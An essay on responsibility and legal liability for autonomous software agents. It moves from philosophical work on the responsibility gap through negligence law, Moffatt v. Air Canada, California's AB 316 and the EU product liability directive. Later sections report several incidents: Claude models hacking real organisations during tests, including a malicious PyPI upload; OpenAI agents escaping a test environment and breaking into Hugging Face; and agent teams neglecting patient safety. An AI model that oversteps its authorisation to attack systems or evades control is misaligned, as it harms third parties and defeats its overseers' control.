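So Nissenbaum's worry has some support, though most of these students did not blame the computer. The sample of 29 men who studied computing also cannot represent the public. Friedman and Millett concluded that a system should make clear to users that a person is responsible for the consequences. They noted that much work on agents instead encouraged users to form a social relationship with the software. Other proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia resemble Shneiderman's, such as returning to direct manipulation or having the system only recommend actions.

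### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought that a responsible person usually existed but was hard to find. Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no such person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
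2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine can neither predict nor sufficiently control what it will do.
3. Nobody else is in a better position to answer for it.
4. Therefore, for some of the machine's actions, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias began with ordinary products. The operator learns how a device will behave from its manual or from common knowledge, and with that knowledge, control passes from the manufacturer to her. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle that worked normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

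He then described a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Such a system learns by trial and error while in use, so it cannot work without making some mistakes.

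Matthias saw the lift as part of a longer process in which programmers lose control over their programs. A traditional programmer writes every instruction and can inspect it. A neural network stores what it has learned across many numbers that nobody can interpret directly, and the code of an evolved program may have no human author. Agents such as search-engine spiders also act out of their makers' sight, so a maker may learn of a fault only much later.

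His first premise is too strong if it requires control over the particular act. A man who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will knock over. People still blame him, because he controlled the lead and knew, or should have known, what such a dog might do. The maker of a learning machine can likewise be to blame for a kind of harm without having foreseen the particular event. Courts consider a similar question when they test whether a harm was foreseeable.

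The second premise is partly true, but makers keep more control than Matthias allowed. In one of his own examples, the designers of a system that looks for lung cancer cells could not prevent every mistake, but they made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. They chose which kind of error patients would face. The lift manufacturer could similarly add a fixed rule that no call may wait longer than five minutes, whatever the system has learned.

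The third premise leaves out the people who decide to use the machine. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), by the philosopher Deborah Johnson and her colleagues in the magazine *Technology and Society*, argues that a responsibility gap would be due to human decisions "to deploy technologies without knowing how they will behave". On this view, the people who choose to release an unpredictable agent must judge whether it is safe and reliable enough for its task. Matthias partly conceded this in a footnote. He wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but called that "a different point". It is hard to see why it is different, since the manufacturer would have done something wrong that led to the harm.

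Matthias also argued that society could not do without learning machines, so a safe alternative might not exist. This defence is reasonable for the lung cancer system, which he said was for places with no experienced pathologist, but poor for another of his examples, a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then injures a child.

The remaining gap is smaller. If a maker tests an agent thoroughly, limits what it can do and warns its users, and the agent still causes harm in a way nobody had reason to expect, then perhaps no one is to blame. Matthias likewise thought no one was to blame when a technician on Earth lost a vehicle in a hole while steering it through a sandstorm on Mars. Society already treats such cases as accidents and shares the cost through taxes or insurance. Learning machines may make such accidents more common.

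It is also hard to say how much blame a careless release deserves. Two companies may take the same unjustified risk with the same kind of agent, and only one agent may hurt somebody. The companies are equally to blame if blame depends only on the choice to release, but the unlucky one is more to blame if the outcome matters too. The reply that release is a choice shows that somebody did wrong, but it does not settle the older dispute over whether outcomes affect blame.

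### Evil without responsibility

Johnson and her colleagues held that responsibility stays with people. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders thought it useful to say that a program could itself act well or badly, even though it was not responsible. Their paper *Artificial Evil* starts from the traditional distinction between moral evil, which people produce, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. It argues that autonomous agents in cyberspace have revealed a hybrid kind.

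In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders defined an agent by three properties. It is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system has these properties depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. They treated morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it.

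For example, a mail agent might learn from its user and sometimes act unprompted, with the threshold set at never deleting an unread message. If the agent deletes one, it is evil by this definition, even though it has no feelings or free will and doesn't understand what a message is. People can use the definition to identify a harmful agent and stop it before they have decided whom to blame, which is useful when an inquiry may take months. But "evil" is a strange word for a faulty mail program, and it could easily encourage the scapegoating that Nissenbaum described.

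The dependence on a level of abstraction is a more serious weakness. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of an agent from the designer's. In the designer's view, an agent that cannot modify the table of rules that controls it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. A program may therefore look adaptable to its user while its designer sees only fixed rules. The designer's view is more informative for deciding who should have prevented a harm.

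In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) called computers moral entities but not moral agents. She disagrees with Floridi and Sanders less than this suggests, since they did not claim that their moral agents were responsible for anything. The practical difference is that Floridi and Sanders would direct an investigator to the program's behaviour, while Johnson and colleagues would direct the investigator to the people and customs around it.

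Their example is a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver care from doctors elsewhere. Engineers must make sure it was properly tested, the hospital must train the people who operate it, and whoever buys it must check that it will not conflict with the hospital's procedures. Investigators who treat the robot as mere equipment may overlook everyone except its operator. Johnson and colleagues want developers to assign such duties early, because the design may later make some assignments impossible. For instance, if a vehicle has no recorder, investigators have less evidence of what happened in a crash.

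They also ask people to state precisely what an "autonomous" machine does by itself. A drone that can take off and land alone may still need an operator to watch it in unusual conditions, and she cannot do this properly if everyone believes the drone needs no operator.

Johnson and colleagues show that people can prevent many responsibility gaps, but not that they always will. Their principle that responsibility lies with human beings is partly a proposal about how society should arrange things. They cite with approval two agent researchers, Mamdani and Pitt, who wanted an agent's owner to assume responsibility for "all possible behavior" of the agent while it acts for her. An owner can accept an obligation to answer for everything her agent does without necessarily deserving blame for all of it.

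### A misconfigured test and a reckless model

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In September the company published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and changed its explanation.

An outside partner had built the four tests, which required a model to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. According to the instructions, the model had no Internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and the connection was open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

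In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Its researchers later reran parts of the record with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless, which Anthropic defined as pursuing a task even when this could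 cause harm. The company also regretted relying on what the models said they believed.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened without the open connection, so whoever misconfigured the environment was at fault. But the connection did not make a model attack anyone, so the misconfiguration cannot excuse the company that trained the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related case from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing. The institute gave Mythos 5 Internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

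The right division of blame also differs between incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear limits in the instructions might well have prevented that attack, so much of the blame lies with the people who prepared and approved the test. Mythos 5 ignored stronger warnings, which suggests that its training was more at fault.

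Anthropic is responsible in two roles, as the designer of the models and as the organisation that ran the tests. It could not have predicted the PyPI upload, so Matthias's second premise is true of that act. But it had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, and it chose to let models with hacking skills work for 10 to 34 hours at a time with their safeguards off. It had enough knowledge and control to be accountable for checking that the tests were sealed. The owners of the attacked systems had no part in designing the models or running the tests.

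Calling a model reckless describes how it tends to behave, which helps engineers correct it, but does not make the model a person who can owe the victims an apology. Anthropic could not identify a single cause in the training. It reported that in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was judging its own conduct, but it also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

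### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

Each of those incidents involved one agent working alone. Teams of agents can reproduce the problem of many hands among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety goal and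 the cost goal.

Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two weaker models, the differences were 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the models, at 3 points. Good behaviour by a single agent, or on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies of the same model will behave.

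Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they found it. Some ignored it or left it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference fell to about 4 points. This is a statistical association based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the difference much less clearly.

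Each programmer had a defensible reason for keeping to its own part, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do damage. Reviewing one another's code did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, and combining this with a written statement of the safety requirements worked most reliably. A similar arrangement also helped teams that wrote consulting proposals, but all the experiments used Claude models.

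A software agent serving as safety lead is responsible only in the sense that it has a job to do, and a person still decides whether to appoint one. Given these findings, a company that appoints no safety lead to a team doing dangerous work will find it harder to claim that the resulting failure was inevitable.

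## Legal liability for behaviour nobody foresaw

A court can order someone to pay for the damage an agent has done without deciding who is morally to blame, but it needs a rule for choosing who pays. For ordinary products, the legal writer Steven Frank listed three groups that might be responsible: the makers, the sellers, and the buyers, who may have misused the product. *The Law and Policy of Autonomous Software Agents* (Wobbrock, 1998) takes up Frank's suggestion that a device able to exercise judgment might itself come under scrutiny.

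In the same year Wobbrock and Carey Heckman of Stanford Law School published a short legal guide for designers. Heckman and Wobbrock, in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, worked from three invented cases:

- A network consultant sends mobile agents to collect information about a client's server, and one of them damages it. The client sues the consultant, who blames the agent's developers.
- "Stockbroker Stanley", an on-screen character in a fine suit, gives investment advice and can buy shares himself. The advice is abysmal, and thousands of people lose money.
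- A desktop agent deletes old files on command. A hacker alters a command so that it would delete everything, and the agent refuses it. The hacker then installs a program with the harmless name "save" that does the same damage, and the agent runs it. The user considers suing the company that made the agent.

### Negligence, proximate cause and product liability

Negligence is carelessness for which the law makes a person pay. According to Heckman and Wobbrock, an injured person must prove under US law that the designer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind the law holds the designer responsible for. Even then, the designer may have a defence.

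Reasonable care means what a prudent person would have done in the same circumstances, so good intentions are no excuse. Under one common test, leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of an injury (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose the developers of the consultant's agent could have tested it on more kinds of server for $10,000, and that without the tests it had a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000, so they should have paid for the tests. What other designers do is evidence of reasonable care, but a designer cannot rely on an outdated custom.

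Causation has two parts. First, the carelessness must be a cause in fact, which roughly means that the harm would not have happened without it. Every accident has countless causes in that sense, so a court must also decide which ones carry legal responsibility. Lawyers call these proximate causes.

The lawyer Curtis Karnow used an example to show that the choice of cause depends on context. If someone lights a match and a factory burns down, the match is the obvious cause. But suppose the factory tests matches, and has safely lit billions of them in a fireproof room filled with inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in and the building explodes. Most people would now blame the leak, although the match played the same physical part as before. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, concluded that courts choose the cause according to social policy and ordinary ideas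 of what is reasonable.

Their main test is foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have expected the type of harm that occurred. The designer need not have foreseen how bad it would be. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined a faulty agent that makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly. If the beep startles someone into dropping the laptop, a court could hold the designer liable. If it sets off an avalanche in the Swiss Alps, the designer probably would not be liable, because nobody would expect that type of harm.

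The case of the file-deleting agent is harder, because a criminal's act came between the designer's mistake and the damage. Karnow noted that such a crime frees a defendant from liability only if the court considers it unforeseeable. The company had protected its agent against one dangerous command, which suggests it knew the risk. But the protection is also evidence that the company took some care, and a court might decide that no reasonable designer would have anticipated the second trick.

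The injured person's own conduct can also reduce or eliminate what he recovers. Suppose a user ignores a warning not to install a test version of an agent on a certain computer, and the agent erases his hard drive. If a court finds him 90% at fault and the designer 10%, he recovers 10% of his loss in some states. In others he recovers nothing, because his share of the fault is above a cutoff such as 50%. If he read and understood the warning and went ahead anyway, most states would not hold the designer liable for negligence.

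Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the company was. Nissenbaum wanted a similar rule for defective consumer software. The usual justification for strict liability is that consumers would struggle to prove negligence, while producers can insure against losses and are better placed to prevent them. A product may be defective because one copy was made incorrectly, because it lacked an adequate warning, or because of its design.

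In 1998 the doctrine was of limited use in cases involving software agents, because it covered tangible products, not services, and no court had yet extended it to software. Heckman and Wobbrock thought that an agent sold to the mass market would probably count as a product, but that one built for a single customer might not. Most states also excluded purely financial losses, so Stockbroker Stanley's clients would have needed a different claim.

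### How an agent's traits move the blame

Heckman and Wobbrock argued that four traits of agents complicate these rules. Autonomy and a human-like appearance shift blame towards the designer, while the effects of mobility and adaptation are less clear.

Heckman and Wobbrock wrote that with ordinary software it is often easy to trace damage to a user's mistake, just as the driver is normally at fault when a car goes straight into a wall. The user of an autonomous agent may instead try the delegation defence, "but my agent did it". Courts had not accepted such defences, so Heckman and Wobbrock expected users to blame designers. They expected the agent's autonomy to make this argument more persuasive, since the user did not directly control what happened.

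They supported the courts' position by remarking that microchips are too dumb to do anything except follow instructions. This fits badly with the rest of their paper, which depends on agents being different from ordinary programs. A better reason for rejecting the defence is that delegating is itself the user's act.

An agent that moves between computers can expose both its user and its designer to liability. Many states had laws against unauthorised access to computers that applied even without intent to harm, so a user might be liable if her agent entered a system without permission. An uninvited agent also uses the host's processing time, and a federal court had treated the unauthorised use of computer time as theft of property. Asking the user before each visit would reduce the risk but would be impractical for an agent that moves quickly among many servers. Heckman and Wobbrock asked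 whether designers are responsible for everything their agent does wherever it goes, but said only that there was no precedent.

An agent's ability to adapt may excuse its designer. Two copies of the same agent can behave differently after a year with different users, and it may be unreasonable to expect the designer to foresee every result. The user has little control over how the agent learns, so she may not be at fault either. Heckman and Wobbrock nevertheless concluded that humans are ultimately responsible for what their creations do, and they did not expect anyone to put an agent on trial.

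That conclusion is true in that the agent cannot pay, but it doesn't guarantee that any person will. If the designer could not have foreseen the adaptation and the user was careful, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. In an expanded version of the paper, Heckman and Wobbrock (1999) acknowledged that victims should sometimes bear all or part of their losses.

The expanded version also contains design advice that limits how far unpredictability excuses a designer. Designers should slow an agent's adaptation so that people have time to notice dangerous changes. They should let it make decisions based on clear standards, such as shutting off power above 120 km/h, but not on fuzzy ones, such as whether a fabric will look attractive enough to buy. A designer who ignores such precautions may have been careless even if she could not have predicted the change that caused the damage.

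A person who falsely presents himself as an expert is liable to customers who rely on his advice. People tend to attribute competence to a convincing human-like character on screen, and Stanley looks and talks like a financier. Since Stanley cannot be liable, Heckman and Wobbrock expected a court to hold liable the designer who gave him that appearance.

### Karnow's air traffic system

Karnow thought the problem went much deeper. He asked readers to imagine Alef, a system that guides aircraft through a region and in and out of its airports. Alef is a shifting collection of agents that run in aircraft, control towers, airport vehicles and satellites. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of the agents, pilots, controllers and weather stations wrote others, and Alef's own agents write more as needed. Alef has no central reasoner, and it may route the same flight differently on different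 days. In an emergency it can take control of an aircraft.

Karnow based his forecast on experimental programs that solved small problems by analogy, written by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his group. The flexibility that let these programs find insightful answers also sometimes led them to bizarre ones. Karnow expected the same of Alef. It might attribute an aircraft's sudden descent to a fuel problem when the pilot was avoiding a collision. It might learn that collision warnings sound long before a crash is near, and start routing aircraft closer to obstacles. Or it might take electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running.

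His argument that nobody would be liable for such failures has four premises:

1. A person is liable only if she should have foreseen the type of harm that occurred.
2. Systems like Alef will sometimes fail in ways that nobody could have foreseen.
3. The causes of such a failure are so entangled that a court cannot select one as the proximate cause.
4. Constraints that would make the system predictable would also make it useless, so nobody is at fault for leaving them out.

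He concluded that tort law, which governs compensation for civil wrongs, could not deal with these cases. He proposed replacing lawsuits with a registry that would certify agents and compensate their victims.

### Could the courts deal with Alef?

Negligence requires a foreseeable type of harm, but other forms of liability do not depend in the same way on what the defendant should have expected. Under strict product liability, a court asks whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. Karnow correctly replied that even strict liability requires a cause in fact, but that objection concerns tangled causes rather than foresight.

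An employer's liability for employees is a closer comparison. If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job and causes an accident, the company pays, even if its managers were careful and did not foresee that accident. California courts ask whether the employee's conduct was so unusual or startling that it would be unfair to treat the loss as a cost of the business. By that standard, an organisation that used Alef to direct aircraft would find it hard to avoid paying for a collision.

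The comparison with employers is imperfect, because an employer is liable for a wrong the employee committed, and Alef cannot legally commit one. A court could extend the existing rule by asking whether a human controller who did the same thing would have been careless. Frank expected something like this, writing that the standards for humans and machines would start to merge as their tasks became more alike.

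Karnow claimed that people are not liable for the unforeseeable pathological acts of their human agents. He cited a case about a mass shooting at a McDonald's restaurant, in which the court held that the company was not liable for the customers' deaths. But the gunman was a stranger, not an employee. The case is about when a business must protect its customers from outsiders, so it does little to show that employers escape liability for what their staff do.

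Whether Alef's failures are unforeseeable depends on how one describes them. Legal foreseeability depends on the type of harm, so a collision caused by a faulty air traffic system is foreseeable even if nobody foresaw that the agent would learn to discount collision warnings. Karnow's other example, in which Alef cuts off the neighbours' electricity, is a better case of unforeseeable harm, because few people would expect that from a system for directing aircraft.

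Karnow anticipated this reply, writing that it is not enough to expect damage of some undifferentiated kind, since people expect that of most software. This limit is fair, because every accident would be foreseeable if "something may go wrong" were specific enough. But no accident would be foreseeable if a court required every detail, and a mid-air collision is far more specific than "something may go wrong". Karnow's registry also depended on estimating how risky each agent was, and it is hard to call a risk unforeseeable if an insurer can price it.

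Foreseeability also changes with experience. Karnow observed that bars were once not liable for drunk customers who drove away, but that some later were. He accepted that people could easily add a constraint to Alef once they knew about a problem. So if his argument protects an operator after the first strange accident, it gives much weaker protection after the second.

Karnow's premise about tangled causes is his best, though courts have ways of dealing with uncertainty about who caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two people fired in a victim's direction and nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The California court held both liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. In a later case about the drug DES, the same court allowed a victim who could not identify the manufacturer to recover from several companies in proportion to their market shares. Karnow replied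 that these decisions shifted the burden of proof but still required a cause, and that courts had refused to extend them to asbestos.

Heckman and Wobbrock described the burden-shifting rule more broadly than Karnow, writing that when successive acts of different people cause a harm, those people must prove who was responsible. Karnow's narrower account is more convincing for Alef, because both shooters in *Summers* had been careless, whereas hundreds of authors might each have written a reasonable agent. Strict liability does not solve this problem either if the failure arose from how the agents interacted and none of them was defective alone.

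A victim would not always have to work out which agent caused the harm, though, because a court could ask whether the organisation that put Alef in charge of the airspace tested and supervised the whole system properly. Similarly, an airline can be liable for its crew's mistake without proof of which crew member made it. Air traffic control is an odd example for Karnow to choose, because one authority normally runs it. His premise is much more persuasive on an open network, where agents belonging to strangers interact and nobody is in charge of the result.

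Constraints would not have to make Alef useless. Karnow admitted in passing that they are a matter of degree, but still concluded that general ones would "eviscerate" such systems. As with Matthias's lift, the designers could add one fixed rule, here a minimum distance between aircraft, and leave Alef free to choose routes, heights and speeds. They could do this without knowing in advance why Alef might break the rule, because everyone in aviation knows that close approaches are dangerous.

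Even so, this claim could matter in court. According to Heckman and Wobbrock, most states considered a design defective only if the designer could have removed the danger without seriously reducing the product's usefulness. If Karnow was right about constraints, Alef's design would pass that test. It might still fail in the states that asked whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, since passengers expect their aircraft to avoid collisions. The claim would not help an employer, because a company whose work requires drivers to use their own judgment is still liable when they use it badly.

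### Contracts made by electronic agents

Karnow feared that legislators who did not understand the technology would pass extravagant laws. The first important US rules on electronic agents were modest and dealt with contracts, where the issue is whether someone is bound by a deal.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that takes effect only in states that adopt it. Forty-nine states have done so, and New York has its own statute on electronic signatures. The model law defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond without human review. Two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The drafters' commentary treats the agent as a tool and holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that agents might one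 day act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition accordingly.

Under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned. The Act does not specify when an action is attributable to someone. Both laws are still in force and leave room for ordinary contract law, including the rules on mistakes.

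Under these laws, the user whose agent bought a ticket for the wrong day cannot argue that there was no contract because she never saw it. The 1999 model law lets a person cancel after making an error with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. But this covers only her own errors. If her agent confused the dates, she has to rely on the general law of mistake or a claim against whoever supplied the agent.

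### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was wrong, as another page on the website made clear, and the airline refused to pay.

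Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

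Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, close to what Heckman and Wobbrock had predicted for Stockbroker Stanley. But they expected the designer to be liable, and Moffatt won against the company that offered the chatbot to its customers. Their paper mostly divided the blame between designer and user, and gave little attention to companies that use agents to deal with the public.

The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also did not have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen the error, because Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A wrong answer about fares is also a foreseeable mistake for a customer-service program.

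### AB 316 and the EU directive

Courts have long resisted the defence that "my agent did it", and California has now written that resistance into statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. It applies to a defendant who developed, modified or used artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026).

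The statute still allows a defendant to present any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to argue that someone else was partly at fault. The state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The plaintiff must still prove her case, which in a negligence claim includes proving proximate cause, according to another analysis for the Legislature.

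Under AB 316, Alef's operator could not defend itself only by saying that Alef caused the collision autonomously. But it could still argue that no reasonable operator would have foreseen such a failure, or that a radar manufacturer's agent was mostly to blame. Those are Karnow's main arguments, and the statute allows them. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) called the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but its power will depend on how courts treat a defendant who argues that the harm was unforeseeable because the AI was autonomous.

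The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses more of Karnow's argument. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over a network. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

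The directive also makes it easier for a victim to claim compensation when the causes of the damage are complicated. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the whole amount from any of them. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

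But the directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for work. A passenger hurt in an Alef collision could claim under it, but a user with a ticket for the wrong day could not, because she has lost only money. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

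A version of Karnow's argument about unforeseeable failures still applies here. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is harder than proving that the company itself did not know about the defect. Member states may also remove the defence in some circumstances.

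The directive has been in force since December 2024, but it covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. Courts have therefore had no chance to decide how the new directive applies to a learning agent.

### California's suit against OpenAI

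On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI itself had announced the break-in on 21 July. Since the attack itself is therefore not in serious dispute, the disagreement is over what OpenAI should have expected.

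California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately removed or left out safeguards during testing, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He also alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

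In the same complaint Bonta alleges that the models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with the harm being foreseeable, because a type of harm can be foreseeable even when its details are not. The same distinction weakens Karnow's argument. OpenAI may have had no way to predict which company its agents would attack or how, but it could still have foreseen that they might attack someone if it knew that they were skilled at hacking and sometimes took destructive actions to complete a task.

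Some of the allegations need more detail before they support that conclusion. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Incidents before July would be strong evidence that the company had warning of the danger. Later incidents could not show what it should have foreseen in July, but they might support his demand for changes now.

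These are allegations, which the state makes "based on information and belief", and no court has yet ruled on them. Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not bringing a victim's negligence claim, so even a complete victory would not establish how a court should treat a claim for damages by Hugging Face. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants an order against the alleged practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost through them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to Boone, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

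Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that, at a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea of passing the blame to machines. OpenAI did not try to shift blame that way in its public reply. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

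That last point could help either side. If other laboratories took similar precautions, OpenAI can argue that it met the normal standard of care, although Heckman and Wobbrock warned that a common practice is no excuse once it has become unreasonable. But if the laboratories had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

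## Control over an agent after its release

California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Losing control of an agent can mean that it got past its limits, that nobody was watching it, or that nobody could stop it. Control therefore includes setting limits before an agent's release, observing it while it runs, and recalling or terminating it. Recall brings an agent back with whatever it has found out, while termination ends it.

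The user, the designer and the host can each have some control over a released agent, depending on where it runs. The user of Maes's mail assistant could set its thresholds, read its record and switch it off, all on her own computer. The operator of a web robot has similar powers, but the owner of a site it visits can refuse its requests or post voluntary rules for robots.

A user can limit a mobile agent before it leaves for another computer, and the agent's designer decides what it will report and whether it will respond to a call to return. But once the agent arrives, the host computer is best placed to monitor and stop it. Telescript, General Magic's system for mobile agents, relied mainly on limits.

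### Telescript's permits

Telescript expressed these limits as permits, which are data that grant an agent its capabilities. As White explained, a permit can grant the right to execute a certain instruction, such as the one that creates other agents. It can also cap how many seconds the agent may live, how many bytes it may occupy or how much computation it may use. If an agent tries to do something it has no right to do, the system blocks the attempt and lets the agent continue, but if it tries to exceed a cap, the system destroys it. The difference makes sense because an agent can continue safely after a refusal, but one that has used up its computation cannot clean up without using more.

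Three parties can each assign the agent a permit: the person or organisation it represents, called its authority; the operator of the place it is visiting, such as a ticket shop; and the operator of the region, a group of places on computers that the same organisation runs. The agent can do only what all three permits allow. White involved all three parties because a faulty or malicious agent threatens all of them.

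Suppose a user sends an agent to a ticket shop in an electronic shopping centre, with these invented permits:

| | User | Ticket shop (place) | Shopping centre (region) | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May create other agents | yes | yes | no | no |
| Lifetime (seconds) | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Size (bytes) | 50,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Computation (units) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

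A single refusal removes a right, and the lowest limit set for each quantity applies. If the agent tries to create a helper to check another theatre, the system refuses and the agent goes on looking for seats. If the seating plans it collects take it over 40,000 bytes, the system destroys it, even though its user allowed 50,000. When it leaves for a florist's in another region, the restrictions of the florist's and its region replace those of the ticket shop and the shopping centre, but the user's permit applies everywhere.

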